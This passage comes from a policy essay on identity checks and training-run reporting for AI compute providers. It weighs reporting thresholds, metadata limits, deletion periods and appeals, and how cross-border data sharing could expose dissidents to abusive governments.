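Defenders of the rules could answer that the training reports would affect very few customers. Allison and Triolo add that most of the important AI companies in friendly democracies had already promised to share details of their training with the US government. This is a good defense of the training reports, but it doesn't justify identity checks on every blog and web shop.

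Whether an identity check is necessary depends partly on whether it works. The i2Coalition quotes a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. But a false identity is much less useful for renting a large AI cluster than for renting a cheap server, so an identity check could pass the necessity test for AI clusters even if it fails for web hosting.

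Some critics offered alternatives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted a "risk-based, privacy-conscious approach". The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes programmes for deterring abuse, perhaps run by a consortium, that could exempt providers from the identity checks. Such programmes could help against hackers, but a government would not learn from them who was training a frontier model.

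Goemans and colleagues write that customer checks for cloud providers have been "deemed incompatible" with other rules, such as those on privacy. Their source is a comment from ITIF opposing the proposal. No court appears to have ruled on the question. They also say that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud-level oversight is legally feasible.

### Which safeguards would help

A high threshold would protect the most people. If screening wrongly matched 1 per cent of people to a watchlist, 60 of the 6,000 people in the earlier example would have to clear their names, compared with two million if providers screened the owners of 200 million websites. Keeping the threshold high would be difficult, because split orders and better algorithms both give governments reasons to lower it. A treaty could require a new privacy assessment before any reduction.

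Sending only company data abroad would remove most of the remaining personal information. The headquarters test that Morrison Foerster describes already relies on company data, and a company code could supply much of that data. This works less well when the ultimate owner is a person, as with the Chinese citizen in Shanghai. The provider would still have to identify that owner, but it could keep the name in its own file and report only "an individual resident in China".

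A rule that limits sharing to metadata needs to define the term precisely. Chip counts and run dates reveal little about anyone, but metadata also includes login times and internet addresses, which helped to convict Shi Tao. A common form should list the permitted fields and leave out access logs.

American constitutional law gives this limit some support. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, probably doesn't protect usage figures that a provider keeps for its own business, but probably protects encrypted content. Forcing a provider to build a way around encryption might also violate its freedom of speech. The 1986 statute protects usage records even if the Constitution doesn't. Foreign customers outside the United States may get little protection from the Fourth Amendment.

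The limit would be harder to maintain if governments monitored how people use finished models. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a suspicious classifier result combined with a jump in computing could justify looking at selected logs, if this can be done safely. Such monitoring could include reading a journalist's questions to a chatbot, so it should require its own law rather than be added to a reporting form for training runs.

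A country that sends customer data abroad can set limits on its use, but will find it hard to check that they are followed. After the SWIFT affair, the EU and the United States agreed in 2010 that the US Treasury could search SWIFT's payment data only in terrorism cases and that Europol would review its requests. A year later, Europol's data-protection supervisors found the written requests too vague to review properly. An authority that receives compute providers' reports could keep them in a separate system that records every search, and outside inspectors could read the record. This would discourage casual misuse by officials but would not stop an intelligence service acting on its government's orders.

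Deletion dates for customer records limit what a thief can steal and how long an old mistake can cause trouble, but they don't remove copies that a government has already made. The 2024 US proposal's two-year minimum for keeping records is reasonable for the provider that verified the customer. A foreign authority that has closed its inquiry has much less reason to keep them.

Notice and appeal are more practical for compute reporting than for banking, where a bank generally may not tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion. Most compute reports would concern lawful training, and the customer would help fill in the form. The customer could therefore see the report, correct it and learn which authorities had received it, unless a judge approved a delay. If a provider refused a customer because of a mistaken match, the customer would need an answer to an appeal within days. Interpol's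 review body, by comparison, has nine months to decide a request for deletion, which is three times as long as a 90-day training run.

### Abusive governments in a universal system

The engineer in Dublin would probably care most about a rule that kept her file from the government she fled. Tax authorities have a partial model for such a rule. Before a country receives account data under the OECD's standard, experts assess whether it can keep the data confidential. A country that falls short may have to send data without receiving any. In 2018 Switzerland withheld data from Cyprus and Romania because they did not yet meet the requirements.

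A government can have excellent computer security and still jail journalists. A compute standard would therefore need to test how governments treat people, and members would disagree about which governments passed. China would almost certainly object to being judged, and it could point out that the EU's highest court has twice found American protections inadequate. If members exempted powerful countries, the test would not protect people from those countries' governments.

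A strict test would also undermine a universal system. A government that sends reports and receives nothing has little reason to join, and China's data law already requires reciprocity. Without China, the system would lose about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and a customer who splits up an order could place part of it there. But if China were a full member, the police might need only one official request to obtain a dissident's file. Ansari considers tensions of this kind structural and doubts that better engineering alone can resolve them.

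Members could reduce the conflict by sharing different information with different groups. Every member would report the size and dates of large runs under coded customer identifiers, and encrypted matching could add up the sizes. Personal files would normally stay in the country that checked the customer and could move only between governments that had accepted each other's safeguards. If China raised a concern about the Dublin company, the Irish authority would itself question the company and answer China about the training run without naming the directors.

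China and Ireland would then have to trust each other's answers, including China's about a company in Hangzhou. Reviewers could check those answers by reading a sample of files on site with the names covered. Covering the names would make a false owner harder to detect, and governments worried about hidden training runs might not accept that. But a director with relatives in a country that punishes the families of exiles would need at least this much protection.
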